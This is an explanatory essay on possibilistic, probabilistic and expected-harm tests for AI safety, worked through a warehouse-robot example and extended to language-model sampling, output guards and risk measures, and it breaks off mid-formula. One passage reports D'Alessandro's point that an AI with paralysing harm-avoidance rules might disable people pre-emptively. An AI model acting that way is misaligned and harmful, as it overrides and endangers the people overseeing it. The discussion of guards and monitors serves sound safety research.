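# Possibilistic and Probabilistic Definitions of Acceptable AI Behavior

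## Three tests of acceptable behavior

Under a possibilistic rule, an AI system's behavior is acceptable only if it cannot lead to a harmful outcome. A probabilistic rule allows some chance of harm, up to a limit. The limit may apply to the probability that any harm occurs, or to expected harm, which is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

Both kinds of rule are in current use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with a mathematical guarantee, which may be a proof that the system always meets its safety specification or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a probabilistic rule, which is to decline any action whose probability of violating a safety constraint is too high. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines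 risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two, but the obvious way is to multiply them, which gives expected harm.

### A robot and a model of its world

Consider a robot that carries boxes from warehouse racks to a loading dock. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, what it carries and where people are standing. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as advance one square, turn or stop. A *transition* is a step from one state to another after an action.

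The same action can have different results. On a dusty floor, "advance" might bring the robot to the next square with probability 0.98 and make it skid with probability 0.02. These probabilities, which must add up to 1, form a *distribution*. Its *support* is the set of outcomes with probability greater than zero. Here the support contains the next square and the skid, and it would still contain both if the skid had probability 0.5.

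*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions for combining these pieces. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′ for each state s and each action a available there. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as how worn the brakes are.

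A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action. It may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A *trajectory* is the record of one trip as alternating states and actions, s₀ a₁ s₁ a₂ s₂ and so on. A *bad state* is any state on the specification's list of forbidden states, which someone has to write. For example, the list might include every state in which the robot is in contact with a person.

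The model and the policy together fix the probability of every trajectory τ. Write π(a | history) for the probability that the policy chooses action a after a given history. Then

Pr(τ) = π(a₁ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₀ a₁ s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₂) × …

### The tests as formulas

Suppose that every trip ends after a fixed number of steps, so that there are finitely many trajectories. Let B be the set of bad states and let H(τ) be the total harm done along trajectory τ, in whatever units the owner of the warehouse has chosen. A policy passes

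- the possibilistic test if no trajectory with Pr(τ) > 0 contains a state in B;
- the probabilistic test if the sum of Pr(τ), over all trajectories that contain a state in B, is at most λ;
- the expected-harm test if the sum of Pr(τ) × H(τ), over all trajectories, is at most η.

The numbers λ and η are both risk limits, but λ is a probability and η is an amount of harm.

All of these have close counterparts in safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train systems by trial and error under safety constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the constraint. A limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward the system learns to maximize. A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is much harder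 to work with directly, so most researchers approximate it or add assumptions. Other formulations require the cost to stay under its threshold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

Suppose the robot could follow one of three policies. Under Policy A, it drives straight across an aisle where people walk and causes a severe accident on one trip in a million, which the owner scores at 1,000 units of harm. Under Policy B, it takes a detour between narrow racks and scratches a box on one trip in a hundred, at 0.01 units a scratch. Under Policy C, it stays at its charging point. The possibilistic test here forbids only severe accidents, while the probabilistic test counts any harm.

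| Policy | Probability of harm per trip | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per trip | Severe accident impossible? | Probability of any harm at most 0.001? | Expected harm at most 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | fails | passes | fails |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | passes | fails | passes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of bad states. If the owner also forbids scratches, policy B fails the possibilistic test along with A. If the probabilistic test counts only severe accidents, both policies pass it. When both tests use the same set of bad states, a policy that passes the possibilistic test also passes the probabilistic test at every limit, because the total probability of its bad trajectories is zero. In a finite model, the possibilistic test is the probabilistic test with λ set to zero.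 The two tests still give different results for policy A, which very rarely causes a very serious accident.

Whether A passes the expected-harm test depends on the score for a severe accident. A fails at 1,000 units and passes at 500 or fewer, and measuring the robot can't determine which score is right. The limits also matter, since B passes the probabilistic test if the owner raises λ to 0.01. All the figures are per trip, and the comparison doesn't cover how they would change over a million trips.

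Policy C passes every test but moves no boxes. This is why Wachi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that pass the test. They note that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety but less reward than constraints on an average. The loss of reward can be severe because, as Heck and colleagues point out, ruling out every action that could later lead to a bad state with any positive probability may rule out most actions. In a warehouse full of people, standing still, as C does, may be the only policy left, and even that passes only if the model contains no one who could trip over a parked robot.

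### Averages and single trips

An expected-harm limit constrains an average, so particular trips can exceed it by a wide margin. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as a limit on the expected cost of a trajectory and states that this does not guarantee that every actual trajectory stays within the limit. Its main theorem adds that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method selects for use satisfies the limit on average, though a single run of such a policy can still exceed it.

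A small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much this difference matters. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing exactly 5 units of damage every time. If only *expected* damage must not exceed c, an optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, and the average reward and average damage are still both 5. But the chance of going left at least six times in a row is (5/6)⁶, so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage. About one in forty does 20 units or more.

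A limit on an average can enforce a limit on a probability, though it may also reject some policies that pass the probabilistic test. The expected number of steps that the robot spends in a bad state is at least as large as the probability that it enters one, since every trip that enters one contributes at least one step. So if the expected number is at most λ, the policy passes the probabilistic test. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its constraint in this way. Over a trip with T + 1 steps, it adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and subtracts δ/(T + 1) for each safe one. Without discounting of later steps, requiring the expected total to be zero or less means requiring at most δ unsafe steps on average, which keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ.

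A system that satisfies the constraint on the average also passes the probabilistic test for the same δ, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a robot strays into a forbidden zone on one trip in a million and then stays there for 1,000 steps. Its probability of violation is 0.000001, and its expected count is 0.001. With δ at 0.0001, it passes the probabilistic test but fails the constraint on the average. This is a defect if a long stay in the zone is worse than a short one, but in that case the owner probably wanted an expected-harm test.

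### Why the possibilistic verdict ignores the numbers

Even if the possibilistic test is only the probabilistic test with a limit of zero, it deserves its own name because at zero the sizes of the probabilities no longer matter.

We can draw each state as a dot, with an arrow from one dot to another whenever the policy might choose an action that has a positive probability of leading there. (If the policy depends on the past, each dot is a history instead, and the same argument applies.) If a chain of arrows leads from the starting state to a bad state, the policy fails, because the probability of following that chain is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is therefore positive. If there is no such chain, no trajectory with positive probability contains a bad state, and the policy passes. The verdict therefore depends only on the support, meaning which probabilities are positive,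 and not on their size.

Suppose a new coating on the warehouse floor reduces the probability that the robot skids into a person from 0.5 to one in a billion. The possibilistic verdict stays the same, because the arrow for the skid remains unless its probability is exactly zero. Under the probabilistic test, the risk from that skid falls by a factor of 500 million.

This insensitivity is useful, although it looks foolish in the case of the coating. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) remarks that answers about whether something has probability 0 or 1 are less affected by errors in the transition probabilities than answers about how probable it is. If an engineer puts the chance of a skid at 0.02 when it is really 0.03, the possibilistic verdict is still correct even though the risk figure is wrong.

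This advantage depends on the model having the right transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each transition probability as an interval, as often happens when the model comes from data. It defines such a model as stable if every interval either lies wholly above zero or contains only zero. In a stable model, it is clear which transitions exist, and questions about probability 0 or 1 have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP. If an interval runs from 0 to 0.02, however, the transition may or may not exist. Verifying a model with such intervals resembles a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities and can delete a transition by setting its probability to zero. For the robot, the cautious choice is to include every transition whose interval extends above zero.

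### Other meanings of "possibilistic"

The word "possibilistic" has a longer history in other fields, and searches for it mostly turn up a different meaning. The yes-or-no sense, however, is familiar in computer security. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés, 2011) uses the word for approaches that ignore quantities and treat a probabilistic choice as merely a possible one.

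In possibility theory, by contrast, the possibility of an outcome can be any number from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) illustrates this with the number of eggs a man named Hans eats for breakfast, where possibility measures how easily he can eat that many. Eating three eggs has a possibility of 1 but a probability of only 0.1, and eating eight has a possibility of 0.2 and a probability of 0. The probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but the possibility is the larger of their two possibilities.

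The two senses coincide in a special case. *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2025) describes "all-or-nothing" information, where every state has a possibility of either 0 or 1 and the theory reduces to a set of possible states. An event is then possible if it overlaps with that set and necessary if it covers all of it. In these terms, a policy passes the possibilistic test if reaching a bad state has possibility 0, or equivalently if avoiding all bad states has necessity 1.

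Outside that special case, the results are not interchangeable. *Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties Based on Possibility Measure* (2012), for instance, adapts standard methods for checking safety properties ("nothing bad should happen") to models with graded possibilities, so a system can satisfy such a property to a degree. "Possibilistic" also has a looser meaning in the study of disasters. *Possibilistic thinking*, a 2008 article by the sociologist Lee Clarke, recommends paying more attention to the consequences of extreme events, without ignoring how likely they are. By the definitions above, that advice is closer to the expected-harm test than to the possibilistic one.

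### What has to be settled

The choice of test for a real system depends on which one matches what people want and which one can be checked, and these may be different tests. The staff who share the aisle with policy A may find a one-in-a-million chance of injury intolerable, or they may accept it, as they accept the same odds every time they drive to work. Checking the possibilistic test requires a complete list of what can happen but no probabilities. The probabilistic test requires a trustworthy upper bound on a probability that may be far too small to observe in practice. The expected-harm test requires both that bound and a scale of harm.

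## What counts as a possible harm

The possibilistic test depends on what can happen, and "can" has several meanings. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 40 seconds to cross an aisle at three in the morning. The building is empty and the nearest person is ten kilometers away. A cleaner who sometimes works late went home half an hour ago, but the owner hasn't checked the door log and doesn't know the building is empty. The engineers' model of night work contains no people. Whether this trip could injure someone depends on which meaning of "can" the test uses.

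| Meaning of "possible" | An injury is possible if | Answer for this trip |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | its description contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Physically possible | the laws of nature and the present state of the building allow it | No, because nobody can reach the aisle in 40 seconds |
| In the model's support | the model gives it a probability above zero | No, because the model contains no people |
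| Not ruled out by what we know | the owner's information is consistent with it | Yes, because the cleaner may still be there |
| Possible in close circumstances | little about the actual situation would have to differ | Yes, because the cleaner need only have stayed a little longer |

Logical possibility is too broad for any practical test, since the robot could turn into a tiger without contradiction. Physical possibility depends on what we hold fixed. The laws of nature alone allow the robot to hit someone in that aisle, but it can't if we also hold fixed that everyone is far away. We may also be unable to rule out things that can't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous. For all she knows, it could poison her, but the species has no poison, so there is no such risk.

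The formal test uses the model's support, so an engineer can check it, but its result is only as reliable as the model. If the model omits the cleaner, the test will pass a policy that could injure her on another night. The cautious course is to include every outcome that present knowledge doesn't rule out and to accept that some, like the snakebite, will turn out to be impossible. Deciding when data can justify leaving out an outcome is a separate problem. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI avoid relying on one model by considering many possible worlds.

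### Impossible events and events of probability zero

In a finite model, an outcome is impossible exactly when its probability is zero. This stops being true when there are infinitely many outcomes.

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that the first n tosses match a given infinite sequence s is 1/2ⁿ. The whole sequence can match only if its first n tosses do, so the probability of a complete match is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and therefore zero. The same is true of every other sequence, yet one of them will occur. An answer on AskPhilosophers contrasts this with the first toss landing both heads and tails, which also has probability zero but is impossible. No sequence fits that description, so the event is the empty set, whereas the event that the tosses match s is a set with one member and is therefore possible.

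The possibilistic test's formula covers only trajectories with positive probability. If the robot makes random choices forever, every trajectory may have probability zero, so a policy that hits someone every day would pass. The test has to require either that the bad trajectories have a *total* probability of zero or that no bad trajectory exists.

For a robot that moves in separate steps through finitely many states, these two conditions give the same result for entering a bad state, because any chain of arrows that leads to one is finite. They differ for harms that take forever. Suppose the robot is blocking a fire exit and tosses a coin every minute, leaving only if it lands heads. It could toss tails forever and never leave, but the probability of that is zero.

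Continuous quantities raise the same issue. If the robot's braking distance can be anything between one and two meters, each exact distance may have probability zero. Mathematicians therefore count a distance as part of the support if every interval around it has positive probability. The difference between zero probability and impossibility seldom matters in practice, because a person in the robot's path takes up more than a single point.

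### The paralysis objection

A much more serious problem is that the possibilistic test may forbid almost everything. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a rule against any behavior with a nonzero probability of causing serious harm and concludes that it would leave an AI system unable to act. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An action is acceptable only if there is no possible outcome in which it contributes to a serious harm.
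2. Every action changes later events, if only by shifting their timing.
3. For almost any action, some possible chain of events leads from those changes to a serious harm.
4. Therefore almost no action is acceptable.

Suppose the robot delivers a box one minute early. The truck then leaves one minute early and, at a junction, hits a cyclist it would otherwise have missed. This could happen, so delivering the box early fails the possibilistic test. A late truck can also hit a cyclist, so if standing still counts as an action, it fails too and the robot has no acceptable option. If standing still is exempt, the robot never moves. A test that only accepts or rejects actions also cannot rank the ones it rejects. In D'Alessandro's example, a system must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, and it is crucial that it chooses the thousand deaths.

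D'Alessandro discusses a related argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in which the harms are close to certain, so ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't answer it. They point out that everyday actions shift the timing of conceptions and so change which people will exist. Those people will both suffer and cause harm. If the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for conferring benefits or against merely allowing harm, it seems that we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill present this as a problem for moral theories with those asymmetries, not as advice.

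Paralysis may not even be safe. D'Alessandro points out that a capable system with such principles might expect people to use it later for actions its rules forbid and disable those people first.

### Ways to let the system act

The warehouse owner can narrow the set of bad states. If the set contains only contact between the robot and a person, the cyclist no longer counts, and premise 3 becomes a claim about the warehouse that engineers can check and perhaps refute. But a robot that passes this test may still contribute to any harm the owner left out.

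Restricting the operating conditions also weakens premise 3. If gates keep people out of the aisle while the robot moves, no route in the model leads to contact. The verdict holds only while the gates work. Gates fail, so someone has to either count a failure as possible, in which case the robot again can't acceptably move, or estimate how probable a failure is.

Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing and reject only those that make matters worse. D'Alessandro endorses the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's version of this as the right answer to Mogensen and MacAskill. Unruh holds that if an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Sending a truck early is as likely to prevent a collision with a cyclist as to cause one, so the early delivery is fine.

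Comparing an action with doing nothing works well only if the comparison uses probabilities. A purely possibilistic comparison might reject an action only if it adds a bad outcome that was impossible before. If there is already a one-in-a-billion chance that a shelf will fall on someone, this rule would allow a robot to ram the shelf and raise the chance to one in two, because the outcome was already possible. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline, for example when the robot is parked in front of a fire exit.

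### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The test could instead exclude any harm whose probability is below a cutoff. Risk managers call this the *de minimis* principle. The US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to use it explicitly, in the 1960s, and regulators of health and environmental risks still use it widely (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, *Varieties of Risk*, 2020).

A cutoff removes individual harms before anyone adds up their probabilities, while the risk limit λ in the probabilistic test applies to the total probability of all bad trajectories. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, similarly distinguish accepting a risk after weighing it from leaving it out of the deliberation, and they object to leaving it out.

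Any exact cutoff is hard to justify. If the cutoff is one in a million, why ignore a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶? Some people have proposed ignoring risks that no one could ever detect, instead of setting a number, but whether we can detect a risk depends on how common the harm already is. If a substance raises the chance of death from 0 to 0.5%, we can identify its victims. If it raises the chance from 10% to 10.5%, it adds just as much risk, but we can't distinguish its effect from random variation. Another proposal is to ignore risks no greater than those that occur naturally, but that would mean ignoring radon, a naturally occurring gas that is plainly dangerous. The philosopher Martin Peterson, who had criticized all of these proposals, settled on a vague limit and treated a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² as clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether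 even this risk is negligible depends on context. In a population of 10²⁰ people, a 10⁻¹² risk of death to each would mean about a hundred million deaths.

If the cutoff depends on context, someone must choose the context, and this choice is the principle's greatest difficulty. Suppose 50,000 warehouses each employ 100 people, and a robot exposes every worker to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The risk of a death in any one warehouse is about one in ten thousand, which the warehouse might reasonably ignore. But the probability of at least one death among all five million workers is over 99%, so if each warehouse applies the principle separately, together they ignore a nearly certain death. To avoid this, a regulator would have to apply the principle globally and consider everyone affected, now and later, along with other risks that people will introduce in the meantime. Lundgren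 and Stefánsson argue that nobody can do this, and that if anyone could, the cutoff would no longer save any effort.

They have a separate objection to ignoring small risks *completely*. Two playground paints are alike in every respect the analyst has to consider, except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the principle treats the paints as equally good. But the harmless paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition uses the playground.

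The paint problem is easy to fix by using the cutoff to decide what needs detailed study and still preferring the safer option when nothing else is at stake. The warehouse problem has no such easy fix, because the error comes from discarding risks before adding them up. Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice, but Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) dispute this defense in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The principle may be useful for setting priorities, provided someone later checks what the ignored risks add up to. The probabilistic test adds up every harm within its scope, though whoever owns the test still has to choose whether that scope is one trip, one warehouse or all of them.

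### Harms that could easily happen

Some philosophers object to measuring risk by probability at all. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, holds that the risk of an event depends on how much the actual world would have to change for it to happen. In his example, everyone has to enter a lottery whose "winner" dies horribly. Each person's chance of being picked is tiny, but only a few colored balls would have to fall differently for that person to be picked, so Pritchard considers everyone at high risk. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine applies the idea to the climber Alex Honnold, who could easily fall to his death even though his skill makes it unlikely.

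On this *modal* account, a disaster at a nuclear plant may be close if the failure of the plant's safety system would be enough to cause it, even if that failure is improbable. Pritchard recommends a backup that starts when the main system fails, so that more has to go wrong before a disaster happens. Someone who judges risk by probability would usually recommend the same thing, because a backup also makes disaster less probable.

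We need cases with equal probabilities to separate the two accounts. Ebert and colleagues discuss two such cases from Pritchard, each involving a hidden bomb that threatens many people. Bomb 1 explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. Bomb 2 explodes if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. The stated odds against an explosion are 14 million to one in both cases, but Pritchard judges Bomb 1 much riskier.

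Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK which bomb they would rather live with. Of these, 55 chose Bomb 2, 17 chose Bomb 1 and 33 had no preference. But most said the *risk* of an explosion was equal, and only about a third thought Bomb 1 was riskier. Many people therefore had a preference that didn't come from a difference in perceived risk.

There are several ways to explain the preference for Bomb 2 without giving up probabilities. A lottery result is easier to imagine than a Polish-speaking Queen, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine. They may also trust the lottery odds more than the odds for Bomb 2, and some people prefer less certain odds when they can only lose. The simplest explanation is that people don't believe the stated odds for Bomb 2. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a similar ten-goal upset. The probability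 of three independent events at those odds all happening is about one in 125 billion, and anyone who suspects that Bomb 2 is much less likely to go off than stated is right to prefer it.

Ebert and colleagues also object to the modal account itself. Suppose someone is about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. The closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself, so if the wall contains asbestos, the risk is as high as it can be. The risk is therefore low only if the wall contains no asbestos, which is what the person wanted to find out. Pritchard responds by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment based on limited information. Someone can then reasonably call the risk low, but the judgment is still false if the wall contains asbestos. We normally want to be able to say that a risk really was low, given what we knew, even when the harm occurred.

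Their alternative, the *normic* account, measures risk by how abnormal an event would be. An event is abnormal if it needs a special explanation. We look for a cause, such as a dead battery, when a car won't start, but not when a particular set of lottery numbers comes up, since some set has to. Bomb 1 is therefore riskier than Bomb 2 on this account too. The risk that asbestos is present isn't automatically high just because it is present, since abnormal things do happen.

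The modal and normic accounts both support what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. If there is a low risk that your car will break down and a low risk of a traffic jam, and nothing else could delay you, then there is a low risk that you will be late. This reasoning can fail with probabilities. The chances of rolling a five and of rolling a six are each 1/6, but the chance of rolling one or the other is 1/3. On the modal and normic accounts, the risk that either event happens is the larger of the two individual risks, and possibility theory combines possibilities by the same rule. People who ignore small risks one at a time implicitly rely on checklist reasoning.

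But taking the larger risk discards relevant information. Bomb 3 is like Bomb 1, except that the six numbers come from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 49. An explosion is about 80 times less probable but just as close and normal, so Bomb 3 is no less risky than Bomb 1 on either account. Ebert and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that our ordinary idea of risk includes both a probabilistic and a normic notion.

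Smith has since built the normic notion into a decision theory that ignores sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of sufficiently improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object to its reliance on a cutoff in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* is Smith's reply, which suggests modifications. Changing the cutoff from improbability to abnormality doesn't help with the 50,000 warehouses, at least, because a fatal accident would almost certainly happen in one of them even if every such accident needed a special explanation.

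### Why a language model can write anything

A language model continues a text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so that probability is positive too. Under this standard way of sampling, any response within the length limit can follow any prompt. If the specification forbids even one such response, the model fails the possibilistic test.

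We can infer very little about danger from the failure. A harmful answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ and will never appear in practice. (Computers round some very small numbers to zero, which accidentally makes some responses impossible.) Safety training lowers the probability of harmful responses, but Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability is rarely exactly zero. In one test, they sampled from the same model with the same prompt at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that divides all the scores before the softmax. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The support is the same at both temperatures, so the possibilistic definition gives the same verdict for both.

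Many systems don't sample from the full distribution. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes two common alternatives. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability passes a threshold. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that the next token comes only from the kept set, with the probabilities rescaled, so no other token can occur at that step. Truncation makes some responses impossible, but it selects tokens by probability, not by harm. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) says the purpose is to remove words that wouldn't occur in the true distribution of text. A harmful word that fits the context will stay in the kept set, and a user can change the context. With k = 40, a token ranked 41st after one prompt is impossible there, but it may rank third after another.

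A model can pass the test reliably only if its outputs are restricted by design. Engineers can mask a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. They can also let the model choose only among approved replies, or among commands such as "advance", "turn" and "stop". It is hard to forbid the right outputs without forbidding nearly everything. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard, a program that blocks or passes each output. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, a guard that makes no mistakes exists exactly when some algorithm can always decide whether a string is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for programs that would perform a harmful action when run, because it would have to solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that,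 since it would mean deciding whether any given program ever stops. In that case, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues warn that "every string is possible" is an assumption that needs support. A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be hard to find. Watching what a program does may be easier than judging its text. If a monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time, it can block a specified list of harmful actions without error.

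For open-ended text, the realistic aim is to make forbidden responses improbable whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second, smaller model that is trained only on permitted topics and isn't given the prompt. The main model proposes a response y of N tokens, and the system returns it only if the main model gives it a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where G(y) is the probability the small model gives it and k is an adjustable number. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. Since y can be proposed at most T times, the probability of returning it is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y) for every prompt, including one designed by an attacker. The bound isn't zero, because the small model gives off-topic text a very low but nonzero probability.

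Emde and colleagues suggest a probability limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. However, their certificate applies to each forbidden response separately, because there are far too many to add up. A million of them, each at the limit, would have a combined probability of one in a thousand. At ten requests a second, that is about one forbidden response every 100 seconds.

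## Probability, expected harm and many small risks

Suppose a supplier states that policy A, which sends the robot straight across the aisle, causes a severe accident with a probability of one in a million. Before comparing this figure with a risk limit, the owner needs to know:

- which event it covers. A "severe accident" could be a death, a broken bone or any contact above a certain speed.
- which unit it applies to. If a trip takes two minutes, one in a million per trip is about 30 in a million per hour of driving, and much more over the robot's working life.
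- which conditions it assumes. If only the tenth of trips made during the day shift can injure anyone, the risk is one in 100,000 on those trips and zero on the rest. Statisticians call the group of cases behind an average its *reference class*, and a day-shift worker should ask for the day-shift figure.
- whether it is a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of similar trips that end in an accident. A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects an accident, and it may be all we have for events that have never happened.

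It also matters whose degrees of belief a safety test uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes a person's actual confidence from the probability that her evidence supports. A safety test should use the probability that the evidence supports, because otherwise a supplier could pass it by being irrationally confident that his robot is safe.

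Even a careful degree of belief can depend on how someone lists the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards fail: technical barriers, a ban on research, alignment and oversight. Someone with no information might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which makes the probability of disaster 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI systems, so they can't work if alignment has failed. If we divide oversight into those methods and all others, and treat the two groups as equally likely, oversight's chance of success drops to 25% and the estimate rises to 9.4%. A further split raises it to 10.4%. Adding a fifth safeguard to cover anything not yet thought of lowers the original figure to 3.1%. None of these changes comes from new evidence about the safeguards, yet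 the last one brings the estimate below a limit of 5%.

### The average and the worst cases

Even people who agree on the probabilities can summarize them in several ways. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst cases. To calculate it for the worst 1%, we rank the outcomes from most to least harmful, take them in order until their probabilities add up to 1%, and average the harm over that 1%. If the last outcome would take the total past 1%, we count only enough of its probability to reach 1%.

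Suppose policy D damages some boxes in 5% of weeks, causing 10 units of harm each time, and policy E brings down a whole rack in 0.4% of weeks, causing 100 units each time.

| Measure | Policy D | Policy E | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of damage in a week | 5% | 0.4% | E |
| Expected harm per week | 0.5 | 0.4 | E |
| CVaR, worst 5% of weeks | 10 | 8 | E |
| CVaR, worst 1% of weeks | 10 | 40 | D |

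The worst 1% of weeks under E consists of the 0.4% with a collapse and another 0.6% with no damage, so the average damage in those weeks is 40 units. If a collapse caused 200 units of damage, D would also have lower expected harm, although E would still have a lower probability of damage.

The choice of 1% or 5% therefore matters as much as the choice of measure. If we average over all weeks, CVaR is expected harm. If we average over a small enough share, it becomes the worst possible harm, which is 100 for E however unlikely a collapse is. At that extreme it works like the possibilistic test, since a policy has a worst-case harm of zero only if no harm is possible.

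### Rare and enormous losses

Expected harm takes every outcome into account, so one very bad outcome can outweigh all the others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, imagine a manufacturer choosing how fast its driverless cars should go. The chance of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and a death −1,000,000. The expected utility is then about 0 for the fast car and 0.4 for the slow one, so the slow car is the better choice, even though the fast car does better on 999,999 trips in a million. If a death had a utility of −100,000 instead, the expected utilities would be about 0.9 and 0.85, and the fast car would be the better choice. The ranking changes when the utility of a death is about −200,000.

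In the example, most people prefer the fast car even when they know the figures. Beckers and colleagues account for this with a weighting function, which adjusts each probability before multiplying it by the harm. If the function sets a probability of one in two million to zero, the fast car ranks higher. This describes how people react, but a regulator shouldn't necessarily copy it. People also overweight small probabilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

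Expected harm is also hard to estimate when losses are rare. Policy A causes 1,000 units of harm on one trip in a million, so its expected harm is 0.001 per trip. An owner who watches 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident and estimating zero. If there is one accident, the estimate will be 0.01, ten times too high. To get the typical error down to a tenth of the true value, the owner would need to watch about 100 million trips.

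Observation can't establish the probabilities of more extreme losses. Suppose someone thinks that a trip has a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a fire that destroys the city, and counts that loss as ten billion units of harm. The fire then adds 0.01 to expected harm, ten times as much as all the ordinary accidents. If the chance is really one in a hundred trillion, it adds 0.0001, a tenth as much as those accidents. Whether the fire is the main risk or a minor one therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody could detect.

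If we capped the harm that any outcome can count for, a system facing a likely disaster would have little reason to avoid gambling, because additional harm hardly counts near the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of risk-seeking among the drawbacks of bounded utilities.

### Harm compared with what?

All the measures so far depend only on the probability of each outcome. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that people also care about what caused the outcome. In their example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

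Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default* action. If a person ends up with outcome y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

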